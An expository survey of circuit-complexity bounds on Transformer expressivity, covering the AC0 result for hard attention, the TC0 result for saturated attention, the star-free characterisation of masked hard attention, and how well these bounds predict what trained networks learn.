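# Circuit complexity bounds on Transformers and how well they predict what Transformers learn

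## Background: Transformers as string recognisers and circuits as a measure of difficulty

A Transformer is a neural network that processes all the symbols of its input in parallel, in a fixed number of layers. Nearly every large language model uses this design. Since 2020, theorists have studied what Transformers can compute with any choice of weights by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that complexity theorists have analysed for decades. They use this comparison to prove that certain kinds of Transformer cannot solve certain problems on inputs of every length.

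Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that Transformers with a drastically simplified form of attention can recognise only languages in AC0, a class defined by weak circuits. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, simplified attention less and proved a bound of TC0, a larger class. Neither theorem covers training, so researchers have separately tested whether such bounds predict what a network learns from data, using small Transformers and pretrained language models.

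### From a string to a yes or no

Theorists mostly study Transformers on yes/no problems about strings. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. For example, PARITY is the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, MAJORITY is the set of those with more 1s than 0s, and DYCK-k is the set of well-nested strings over k kinds of bracket. A model recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in the set, at every length. Theorists use these toy languages as proxies for more useful abilities, such as counting or matching brackets in program code.

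Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the computation step by step. The network first embeds the string by turning the symbol at each position i into a vector (a list of d numbers) and adding a second vector that encodes i. A string of n symbols becomes n vectors.

Attention then moves information between positions. The network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length:

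s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d_key

Softmax attention, the kind in real Transformers, exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum, so that the weights for position i are positive and add up to 1:

α(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, n)]

Position i receives the average of all the values, using these weights. This mechanism is called a head, and a layer usually has several, each with its own matrices. The layer adds the heads' outputs to the existing vector at position i.

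A feedforward step then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the original vector. The attention and feedforward steps together make one layer. After the last layer, the network maps the vector at one fixed position, usually the final one, to a number between 0 and 1. It accepts the string if that number is at least one half.

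A Transformer uses the same layers, heads and weights for inputs of any length. A longer input only adds positions, which each layer processes in parallel.

The model just described is an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other. Language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the output is a next token instead of a decision to accept or reject the string. A decoder can also write intermediate tokens and read them back before it answers. This process, called chain of thought, considerably changes what the model can compute, because each new token adds another pass through all the layers.

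Softmax attention is hard to analyse because its weights are never exactly zero and exponentials rarely have an exact finite binary representation. The early proofs therefore replace it with idealisations. In unique hard attention, a head reads only the highest-scoring position, or the leftmost one if there is a tie. In saturated attention, also called averaging hard attention, a head averages evenly over all positions tied for the highest score. Suppose three positions have scores 2, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, unique hard attention gives 1, 0 and 0, and saturated attention gives ½, ½ and 0. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the softmax weights almost indistinguishable from ½, ½ and 0. Merrill and colleagues justify saturated attention partly by this limit of large scores, since a network's parameters tend to grow during training.

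A small example shows how attention heads can act like logic gates. To recognise bit strings that contain at least one 1, a Transformer can embed each bit as the number 0 or 1 and use that number as the position's attention score. A head with unique hard attention then returns 1 if the string contains a 1 and 0 otherwise, as an OR gate with n inputs does. A saturated head that gives every position the same score returns the fraction of 1s. From that fraction and the length n, the feedforward step can work out whether at least k of the bits are 1, which a single OR gate cannot do when k > 1.

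### Circuits, and why they suit Transformers

Recurrent neural networks, which Transformers displaced in language processing, read a string one symbol at a time and update a state as they go. Theorists could therefore compare them with finite automata and other sequential machines, and place them in the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the kind of grammar or automaton they need. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that this hierarchy suits Transformers badly, because a Transformer computes in a constant number of parallel rounds rather than a long sequence of state updates. If a problem seems to need n steps, each depending on the one before, a Transformer without chain of thought has to find a shortcut that takes L rounds, where L is its number of layers.

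Circuits measure just this. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops, with n input bits at one end and one output gate at the other. Each gate computes a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, of the bits that reach it. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to running time on an ideal parallel computer, as Merrill and colleagues put it. The third measure is fan-in, the number of inputs that a gate may have. (Hao and colleagues count wires instead of gates when they measure size. A circuit with s gates has at most s² wires, so for the classes below the choice does not matter.)

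Merrill and colleagues give the example of a circuit that decides whether a string of five bits contains two 1s in a row. Four AND gates check the four adjacent pairs, and one OR gate combines their outputs. For n bits, the same design needs n − 1 AND gates and one OR gate, and its depth is 2 at every length.

A circuit has a fixed number of input bits, but a language can contain strings of any length. Deciding a language therefore takes a circuit family, which has one circuit for each input length. If the alphabet has more than two symbols, each symbol is first encoded as a short block of bits.

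The circuits in a family need not resemble one another. For example, the circuit for length n could simply output 1 or 0 according to whether the n-th Turing machine (an idealised computer program) runs forever, although no algorithm can determine this for every n. Uniformity rules out such families by requiring one simple procedure to generate the circuits for all input lengths. Usually this procedure is a Turing machine that reads n and writes out the n-th circuit using only logarithmic memory. A Transformer that uses one set of weights for all lengths is more like a uniform family. An impossibility theorem is stronger if it also covers non-uniform families, and the classical ones do.

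One objection to bounds that cover every input length is that real models have a maximum length, so they face only finitely many inputs, which a large enough table could store. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, reply that fixing a maximum length would erase most of the distinctions that theorists care about, that real limits keep growing, and that some predicted failures already appear on strings of at most 50 symbols. This is a fair defence of the method, but the objection still has some force, because a bound over all lengths implies that a given Transformer must fail at some length without by itself showing which.

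### Three classes of circuits

AC0 is the class of languages decided by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates of any number of inputs. Constant depth means that one number bounds the depth for every input length n. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without the size limit, AC0 would contain every language, because a circuit could use one AND gate for each accepted string and join them all with one OR gate. For PARITY on 50 bits, that circuit would need 2⁴⁹ AND gates, more than 500 trillion.

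TC0 has the same limits on depth and size but also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. The gate for k = 3 outputs 1 on the input 110011, which has four 1s. Some definitions use majority gates instead and give the same class.

NC1 circuits have two-input gates, and their depth can grow at most in proportion to log n. Their size is therefore polynomial, since a tree of two-input gates with depth c·log₂ n has at most about n^c gates.

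Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1981 (journal version 1984) that PARITY is not in AC0, and Ajtai proved it independently in 1983. Furst, Saxe and Sipser fix most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs then almost certainly receives a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1, so both become constant. The surviving gates depend on few bits, so one can rearrange and merge layers to reduce the circuit's depth. After a constant number of rounds, hardly any of the circuit remains, but PARITY still depends on every unfixed bit.

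### PARITY from threshold gates

One extra layer of threshold gates is enough to compute PARITY. For four input bits, four threshold gates can test whether at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the bits are 1. Exactly k bits are 1 when "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false. The number of 1s is odd when this happens for k = 1 or k = 3.

| Number of 1s | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | Exactly 1 | Exactly 3 | In PARITY? |
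|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

On the input 1011, for instance, the first three threshold gates output 1 and the last outputs 0. "Exactly 3" is therefore true, so the count is odd and the circuit rejects. The circuit has ten gates in five levels: four thresholds, two NOTs and two ANDs for the "exactly" columns, one OR to join them, and a final NOT because PARITY is the set of strings with an *even* number of 1s. For any even n, the same construction takes 2n + 2 gates in five levels, so a 50-bit input takes 102 gates. PARITY is in TC0 because the depth stays constant and the number of gates grows only linearly with n.

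The construction also shows that MAJORITY is outside AC0. Any threshold question can be turned into a MAJORITY question by appending fixed bits to the string. For example, at least one of four bits is a 1 exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s after we append three more 1s. If AC0 contained MAJORITY, we could therefore replace each threshold gate above with a small AC0 circuit and so compute PARITY in AC0, which Furst, Saxe, Sipser and Ajtai proved impossible. AC0 is thus strictly inside TC0, and both PARITY and MAJORITY are in TC0 but not in AC0.

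TC0 lies inside NC1 because circuits of two-input gates can count the 1s among n bits in depth proportional to log n. In constant depth, they can replace three numbers with two that have the same sum. About log n repetitions reduce the n bits to two numbers, and one last addition gives the count. Replacing each threshold gate with such a circuit increases the depth by a factor of roughly log n, which NC1 allows because the original depth is constant. NC1 circuits can also compute PARITY more directly, by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one bit is left. This takes two rounds for four bits and ten for 1,024.

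### Whether TC0 differs from NC1

Most theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but nobody has published a proof. The natural test case is the problem of deciding whether a list of rearrangements of five objects, carried out in order, puts every object back in its place. A finite automaton can solve this problem with 120 states, one for each arrangement. Barrington showed in the 1980s that every problem in NC1 reduces to it, so the two classes are equal if and only if TC0 contains this problem.

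Known techniques are far from settling whether TC0 equals NC1. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in April 2026 slides on lower bounds for threshold circuits, listed as a big open problem the much weaker statement that TC0 does not contain all of NEXP, the problems a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time. Separating TC0 from NC1 would prove this, because the shuffling problem is in NEXP and would then lie outside TC0.

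As of early December 2026, the question still appears to be open, although AI systems have settled several related ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, indexes the theory results that OpenAI released in October. The index includes a result on depth-three circuits and a proof that parity lies outside QAC0, a quantum counterpart of AC0. None of the titles concerns TC0 and NC1.

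On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP. This does not settle whether TC0 differs from NC1, though it is the result that sounds closest to doing so. VP and VNP concern algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply and whose outputs are polynomials. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent, which is the determinant with its minus signs removed, needs algebraic circuits larger than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not carry over to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker.

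A day later OpenAI proved that a Boolean circuit deciding whether all n items in a list are different needs a number of two-input gates that grows at least as fast as n times a power of log n, the first bound above linear for a problem of this kind (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*). *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) contains a machine-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's algebraic networks to Boolean circuits. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require a bound above every polynomial for a different problem, because this one is already in AC0, since a constant-depth circuit can compare every pair of items in a list.

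The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ calls for some caution, because AI systems have also refuted long-held beliefs about hardness, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported that this refutation lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP result brought it back to 96%. Nobody has offered comparable numbers for TC0 and NC1, but anyone whose argument assumes they differ should say so.

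Transformers with unique hard attention stay inside AC0, which proves without any unproven assumption that they cannot recognise PARITY. The TC0 bound on Transformers with saturated attention rules out solving the shuffling problem, or another of the hardest problems in NC1, only if TC0 and NC1 differ. Avoiding this assumption by proving limits directly for encoders would be difficult, since Kolaitis and Sengupta note that such limits would imply new lower bounds for a family of constant-depth circuits that existing methods cannot handle.

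### Expressible, learnable, and correct at longer lengths

Circuit bounds concern whether a task is expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights solves it. A task is learnable if training on finite data finds such a setting. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, but an expressible task may not be learnable, and PARITY is the standard example. Their survey includes a construction by Chiang and Cholak of a softmax Transformer that recognises PARITY, and an experiment by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which Transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. One suspected cause is PARITY's high average sensitivity, the expected number of input bits whose flip would change the answer.

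Length generalisation means solving inputs longer than any seen in training. It is a separate question because a network can fit all its training lengths with a rule that fails just beyond them. Merrill and colleagues encountered this problem with MAJORITY, which a one-layer Transformer can express. They trained such networks on strings of about 50 bits on average and tested them on strings averaging up to 250. The networks differed only in how they encoded position. Those with no position information did best on the longer strings, followed by those with learned position vectors, and then those with the sine-and-cosine scheme of the original Transformer. The bound is the same for all of them, so it could not have predicted that ranking.

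## Proofs about hard attention: the AC0 bound

### Hahn's proof: fixing a few symbols to capture the heads

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs that Transformers cannot recognise certain languages. It showed that encoders with unique hard attention recognise neither PARITY nor DYCK-k, even with a single kind of bracket. The proof holds whatever functions the layers compute, and even if the values they pass on are not vectors, as long as the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows.

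The idea is easiest to see in a network with one layer and one head that gives its answer at an end marker after the last bit. Each position has a highest score that it can reach with its bit set to 0 or 1. If we take the position whose highest score is greatest (the leftmost in a tie) and set its bit to the value that produces this score, the head attends to that position whatever the other bits are. Flipping any other bit then changes the parity but not the output, so the network fails on strings as short as two bits. With H heads, fixing at most H bits has the same effect, and the network fails on strings of H + 1 bits.

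More layers make this harder, because all n positions in a lower layer have heads, and each head may rank the positions differently. Fixing the top-ranked position of every head could use up the whole string. Hahn instead first fixes the few positions that rank near the top for very many heads, and then sets a small random share of the remaining bits. If one of a head's k top-ranked positions holds the value that maximises its score, the head can read only those k positions. The chance that this fails for a given head falls exponentially with k, but with heads at n positions, a few failures would still be likely in a random draw. However, whether one head fails depends on only a few others, so the Lovász Local Lemma, a theorem from probability theory, guarantees that some choice of bits works for every head.

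After this step, each value in the lowest layer depends on a bounded number of input bits. Hahn then treats that layer as part of the input and repeats the argument for the next one. At the end, at least a chosen share of the bits, say 90%, is still free, but the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. In a long enough string, flipping some free bit therefore changes the parity but not the output.

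For brackets, Hahn starts the string with 0.2n opening brackets, ends it with 0.2n closing ones and then fixes at most another tenth of the symbols. The remaining free symbols still determine whether the string is well nested, but the Transformer's output depends on only a bounded number of them.

The constant c can be enormous. If each value depends on c bits before the proof accounts for a layer, it may depend on c(2^c·k·H + 1) bits afterwards. With one head, and if k = 10 were large enough, c would grow from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. For a two-layer network, the general argument would then yield a contradiction only on strings of hundreds of millions of bits. The one-layer case shows that real failures can occur on much shorter strings than a general proof guarantees.

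Hahn's argument does not apply to some languages because a single symbol can settle whether a string belongs. To recognise the strings made up only of 1s, a head attends to a 0 if there is one, and the network then rejects. A network can also recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, since a head can check for a b in the first half or an a in the second. The argument works only on languages where fixing a constant share of the symbols can leave membership undecided.

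### Three models of hard attention

Hao and colleagues replaced Hahn's probabilistic argument with a translation into circuits, which is simpler and rules out more languages. They compared three models of an encoder.

| Model | What a head returns | What a position can hold | Scores and other functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUHAT (generalised unique hard attention) | The value at the leftmost highest-scoring position | Any mathematical object | Any functions |
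| UHAT (unique hard attention) | The same | A vector of rational numbers | Scores multiply two vectors through a matrix; feedforward networks do the rest |
| AHAT (averaging hard attention) | The average over all positions tied for the highest score | A vector of rational numbers | As in UHAT |

Like real Transformers, UHAT and AHAT also add a position embedding to each symbol's embedding. They may use masking, which hides later or earlier positions from a head.

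GUHAT is Hahn's model with small changes. Like a non-uniform circuit family, a GUHAT may follow a different rule for each input length, so it can recognise some languages that no algorithm can decide. This freedom is unrealistic, but an upper bound is stronger if it holds for a more powerful model. The theorem shows that even this model cannot recognise PARITY.

Every UHAT is a GUHAT by definition. Hao and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that GUHATs can recognise some languages that UHATs cannot. They did prove that AHATs are strictly more powerful than UHATs. An AHAT can simulate a UHAT by subtracting from each attention score a tiny amount proportional to the position's index. This breaks every tie in favour of the leftmost position without reversing any other comparison, so the average is taken over a single position. The inclusion is strict because AHATs can also recognise MAJORITY,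 which no UHAT can.

### A two-layer recogniser for palindromes

Hao and colleagues illustrate GUHAT with a network that accepts strings equal to their own reversal. It has two layers with one head each. On the input "abcca", which it should reject, the positions hold the following values:

| | a | b | c | c | a | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (a, 1, 6) | (b, 2, 6) | (c, 3, 6) | (c, 4, 6) | (a, 5, 6) | (end, 6, 6) |
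| After layer 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (1, 4) | (0, 5) | (1, 6) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | (5, 2) | (6, 2) |

Each position starts with its symbol, its index and the total length, 6. In layer 1, position i reads position 6 − i, its mirror image, and stores a 1 if the two symbols differ and a 0 if they match. Positions 2 and 4 hold b and c, so both store a 1. The end marker reads itself and always stores a 1.

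In layer 2, every position reads the leftmost position that stores a 1 and records its index. The end marker finishes with (6, 2), which indicates a mismatch at position 2, so the network rejects. On "abcba", no letter stores a 1, so the end marker reads itself and finishes with (6, 6), and the network accepts.

GUHAT can recognise palindromes but not PARITY, even though palindromes rank higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. Palindromes need a context-free grammar, while a finite automaton with two states recognises PARITY. The difference for a hard-attention head is that one mismatched pair is enough to show that a string is not a palindrome, whereas PARITY depends on every bit.

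### From the Transformer to a circuit

The proof that GUHAT recognises only languages in AC0 starts by rewriting the network in a normal form, in which positions only store what they have read. Each position's record starts as the triple (symbol, index, length). After each layer, the new record consists of the position's previous record and a full copy of the record that each head read. In the palindrome example, position 2 would store ((b, 2, 6), (c, 4, 6)) after layer 1 instead of (1, 2), and the layer-2 score function would compare b with c.

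This loses nothing, because GUHAT allows any score function and any output function, and these can compute from the records whatever the original network would have computed. Only the order of the scores matters, so Hao and colleagues also replace each score with a whole number, its rank among all the scores that can occur at that input length.

The next step is to count bits. Writing a number up to n takes ℓ(n) = ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ bits, where the brackets mean rounding up. If s bits encode a symbol, a starting triple takes 2ℓ(n) + s bits. Each layer multiplies the size of a record by H + 1, since a position keeps its own record and adds one for each head. After k layers a record therefore has

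(H + 1)^k · (2ℓ(n) + s) bits.

A score in layer k ranks pairs of records from layer k − 1, so it needs at most twice as many bits as one of those records. With fixed numbers of heads and layers, all these sizes grow in proportion to log n.

Any function from b bits to one bit has a depth-3 circuit with one AND gate for each accepted input, and so at most 2^b AND gates. This bound is exponential in n if b = n, but if b = c·log₂ n, it is n^c, which is polynomial. Each function in the network reads only O(log n) bits, so however complicated it is, it has a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size.

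What remains is to build a circuit for the attention step. For each position i and each head, it does the following:

1. For every position j, a lookup circuit computes j's score from the records of i and j (depth 3).
2. For every pair j and j′, another lookup circuit checks whether j's score is at least as high as that of j′ (depth 3).
3. An AND gate for each j combines these checks and outputs 1 if j has the highest score (depth 1).
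4. A NOT and an AND gate check that no position to the left of j also has the highest score. Exactly one position passes (depth 2).
5. AND gates combine each bit of j's record with the result of this test, and OR gates merge the results over all j. Only the winner's record survives (depth 2).

One layer of the Transformer becomes 11 levels of gates at every input length. It uses Hn² lookup circuits for the scores and Hn³ for the comparisons, all in parallel. Forming the new record takes no gates, because it is the old record placed beside the selected ones. After the last layer, one more lookup circuit of depth 3 computes the answer from the record at the end marker. A network with K layers becomes a circuit of depth 11K + 3 and polynomial size, so the language it recognizes is in AC0.

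The resulting circuit family can be non-uniform, which does no harm because the classical theorems about PARITY cover such families too.

### What the count looks like for 1,000 symbols

For example, suppose a network has two layers of one head each and reads inputs of length 1,000 over a two-letter alphabet. The end marker adds a third symbol, so s = 2, and ℓ(1000) = 10. A record has 22 bits at the start, 44 after layer 1 and 88 after layer 2.

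To compute a score in layer 2, the circuit does a lookup on two 44-bit records. Together they have 88 bits, so each bit of the score needs up to 2⁸⁸ terms, about 3 × 10²⁶. The circuit needs a million such lookups, one for each pair of positions, so it is too large to build.

The size of the lookup is still polynomial in n. The two records contain eight numbers between them (four indices and four copies of the length), so doubling n adds eight bits and multiplies the number of terms by 256. The size therefore grows like n⁸. In general, for K layers of H heads, the exponent is 4(H + 1)^(K−1), which does not depend on n. For 12 layers of 12 heads, which is small by current standards, the exponent is about seven trillion.

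Counting only the values that can occur gives smaller numbers. Each circuit handles only one input length, so the stored copies of n are constants. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barceló, 2025) retells the proof with this count. In the example, a position can start with one of 1,999 combinations of symbol and index, which gives at most about 4 million combinations after layer 1. A table of layer-2 scores then needs about 16 trillion entries instead of 2⁸⁸. With one head, the exponent still doubles with every layer.

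The example also shows why a bound over all lengths implies little about any one length. For this network, the construction gives a circuit of depth 25, but combining the bits in pairs computes PARITY on 1,000 bits with only 21 levels and about 7,000 gates. The depth-25 circuit therefore does not rule out that the network recognises PARITY at this length. A contradiction arises only as n grows, because circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot compute PARITY at all lengths. Finding the length at which a particular network starts to fail takes a more specific argument, like the one above for a single layer.

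### Why the count fails for averaging attention

A head with unique hard attention reads one of n positions, so recording which one takes about log₂ n bits. An averaging head can return the average over any subset of positions that tie. A string of length 1,000 has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 non-empty subsets of positions, and with suitable position embeddings they can all give different averages. Recording the result can then take about n bits, and a lookup circuit on n bits has size exponential in n.

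The AC0 bound is false for averaging attention, because an averaging head can count the 1s in a string and so recognise MAJORITY, which is outside AC0.

### What the bound rules out

Furst, Saxe and Sipser had shown that AC0 excludes PARITY, MAJORITY and EQUALITY (the set of bit strings with as many 1s as 0s). By the theorem, GUHAT therefore cannot recognize any of these three languages, and hence neither can UHAT. Hao and colleagues then use EQUALITY to show that DYCK-1 is outside AC0 too.

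Suppose that AC0 circuits could recognise DYCK-1. To test whether a string of n bits has as many 1s as 0s, write an opening bracket for each 0 and a closing bracket for each 1. Then put n opening brackets in front and n closing brackets behind. For example, 1001 becomes

(((( )(() ))))

The four opening brackets in front ensure that the middle part always has something to close, even though it starts with a closing bracket. The whole string is therefore well nested exactly when the middle part has as many opening as closing brackets. For 1101, the string would have five opening and seven closing brackets, and the circuit would reject it. A DYCK-1 circuit for length 3n, with its first n and last n inputs fixed, would decide EQUALITY, which is impossible in AC0. The same holds for DYCK-k with more kinds of bracket, because a circuit for DYCK-k also has to handle strings that use only one kind.

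The bound is not tight. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives a language in AC0 that no UHAT recognises. The language consists of the strings accepted by AC0 circuits that Ajtai had built. These circuits accept every string in which at least two thirds of the bits are 1, reject every string in which at most one third are, and may do either in between. Hahn's argument fixes at most a tenth of the bits so that a UHAT's output depends on at most c others. Once those c bits are fixed too, the output is the same whether the remaining bits are all 1 or all 0, but a UHAT that recognised the language would have to accept in the first case and reject in the second.

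Barceló and colleagues also proved a lower bound. UHAT recognises every language that first-order logic can define using arbitrary properties of single positions, such as "this position is even" or "this is the middle of the string". These languages include all the regular languages in AC0 and some that are not regular, such as the strings of a's followed by equally many b's.

Researchers disagree about whether unique hard attention resembles real attention closely enough for these results to matter. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, defend it by pointing out that trained softmax Transformers fail to learn PARITY, even though Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed one that recognises it. In this respect the weaker model is more realistic. But trained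 Transformers do learn MAJORITY, which unique hard attention cannot express. Unique hard attention therefore seems to be right about PARITY partly by luck, since it rules out both languages for the same reason, yet trained Transformers learn one of them.

### An exact result for masked hard attention

An upper bound does not determine which languages in the class a model can recognise. Yang and colleagues answered this question for a more restricted model, proving that Transformers with unique hard attention, no position embeddings and strict masking recognise exactly the star-free languages. Under strict masking, a position can attend only to positions on one side of it and not to itself.

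Star-free languages are a subset of the regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata recognise. Regular expressions usually build languages with union, concatenation (joining strings end to end) and the Kleene star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. A language is star-free if one can build it from single symbols without the star, using union, concatenation and complement (all the strings *not* in a given language). For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on can be described without a star as the non-empty strings of a's and b's that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The strings with an even number of a's and nothing else are regular but not star-free. *Transformers with unique-hard attention*, a chapter of 2024 lecture notes, gives the intuition in terms of automata, which is that a star-free language can depend on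 whether something happens but not on how many times.

The proof that these Transformers recognise only star-free languages also relies on counting the values a position can hold. Without position embeddings, a position starts with only its symbol. With one head, each layer can at most square the number of possible values, so a two-letter alphabet allows 2 values at the start, 4 after one layer and 16 after two. These take 1, 2 and 4 bits at every input length, whereas the example with positions needed 22, 44 and 88. Because the set of values is finite, a first-order logic formula can describe the whole network. For instance, if ties go to the right, "position i reads position j" means that j comes before i, that no position before j scores higher than j, and that every position between j and i scores lower than j. Logicians proved in 1971 that first-order formulas about the order of symbols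 define exactly the star-free languages.

For the strings of a's, a direct argument gives specific lengths that a network cannot tell apart, which the AC0 bound does not. If each position can attend only to earlier ones, then after one layer all positions except the first hold the same value, because they all read identical a's. After two layers, all positions from the third on hold the same value, and so on. A network with L layers therefore gives the same answer for L + 1 a's as for L + 2, although one of these numbers is even and the other odd. For example, a two-layer network cannot tell aaa from aaaa.

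For the converse, Yang and colleagues used linear temporal logic, which describes strings through statements about earlier and later positions and defines exactly the star-free languages. Its main operator is "since", as in "this symbol is #, and there have been only b's since the previous #". One head can check the second half of this statement by reading the nearest earlier symbol that is not a b and testing whether it is a #. From the last position, the head finds a # in "a#bb#" and an a in "#bab#", so the statement holds only in the first string. Any formula combines such steps, and each "since" takes one more layer of attention.

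The result also explains why hard attention can handle brackets of limited depth. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), Yao and colleagues built a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognises DYCK-k when brackets nest at most D deep. For depth 2, Yang and colleagues showed that the network's values need only a constant number of bits. Their network marks matching brackets that are directly adjacent, then checks that the unmarked ones match too. This disproves a claim by Yao and colleagues that the number of bits must grow with log n even at depth 2, and one of Yao's co-authors confirmed to Yang and colleagues that a lemma behind the claim was false.

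Details that made no difference to the AC0 proof matter here:

- **Ties.** Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, showed that if positions see only earlier ones and ties always go to the left, the model is strictly weaker. If ties go to the right, a head that gives every earlier position the same score reads the one just before it. A head that breaks ties to the left would read the first symbol of the string, and no choice of scores lets it always read its immediate neighbour.
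- **Masking.** In standard Transformers, a position can also attend to itself. Yang and colleagues proved that under this rule the model recognises only those star-free languages in which doubling a letter never changes the answer. It can no longer tell ab from aab.
- **Position embeddings.** With sine and cosine embeddings whose frequencies are rational numbers, the model recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0. It can then check whether a string of a's has even length, because the embedding can mark the even positions, but PARITY remains out of reach. The original Transformer's frequencies are not rational, so this result does not quite cover it.

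The exact result also shows that each additional layer lets a network recognise more languages. Yang and colleagues considered strings over a, b and c that contain k a's in a row after every c is deleted. If positions attend only to earlier ones and ties go to the rightmost position, a network with k layers can recognise this language, but no network with k − 1 layers can, however many heads it has.

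## Proofs about saturated attention: the TC0 bound

Averaging heads can recognise MAJORITY, so the AC0 bound of Hao and colleagues cannot hold for them. Merrill and colleagues proved that Transformers with such heads recognise only languages in TC0, provided that the numbers inside the network stay short. They studied saturated attention partly because earlier work had suggested that training pushes the softmax heads of real Transformers towards it.

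### Saturated attention as a limit of softmax

If m of the n positions tie for a head's highest score, saturated attention gives each of them a weight of 1/m. The head attends to a single position when m = 1 and averages over the whole string when m = n.

Softmax approaches the same weights when a growing constant c multiplies all the scores. For the scores 2, 2 and 1, the weights are:

| c | Position 1 (score 2) | Position 2 (score 2) | Position 3 (score 1) |
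|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.4999999995 | 0.4999999995 | 0.000000001 |

To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential. If the score of position k lies g(k) below the highest, each of the m tied positions has the weight

1 / (m + sum of exp(−c·g(k)) over all lower-scoring positions k).

As c grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the weight tends to 1/m. Merrill (2019) proved this limit in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*. A network's scores scale up if its parameters grow. For instance, doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples every score.

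Merrill also tested whether limits of this kind describe trained recurrent networks. In the limit, a simple recurrent network has only finitely many states, so it should not be able to count. But one with two hidden units learned to predict where a string of a's followed by equally many b's ends. It was trained on strings with up to 1,000 of each letter and still succeeded on strings with 2,000 to 2,200. When Merrill added a little random noise to its hidden state, its overall accuracy fell from 100% to 49.9%. The LSTM, a recurrent network that can count even in the limit, stayed at 99.9%. The limit therefore predicted what the networks could do robustly, but it did not account for strategies that depend on exact intermediate values.

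Attention also needs a larger c for longer strings, because the sum in the formula has up to n − 1 terms. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that if one position among N receives at least 99% of the weight, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least ln(99(N − 1)). This minimum difference is 9.2 for 100 positions, 12.9 for 4,000 and 18.4 for a million.

The order of the two limits therefore matters. If the string is fixed and the parameters grow, softmax attention becomes saturated. If the parameters are fixed and the string grows, which is the case circuit bounds concern, softmax moves away from saturated attention. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that when the input vectors come from a finite set, every softmax weight eventually falls below any given threshold as the string grows. They also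 trained a one-head network to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at those sizes but spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

### Whether training pushes heads towards the limit

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the norm of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. After t training steps the norm was almost exactly proportional to √t, while the direction of the parameter vector changed less and less. The norm also grew in every small language model they trained. They proved that if all parameters keep growing at the same rate, the network's output on any input converges to that of a saturated network.

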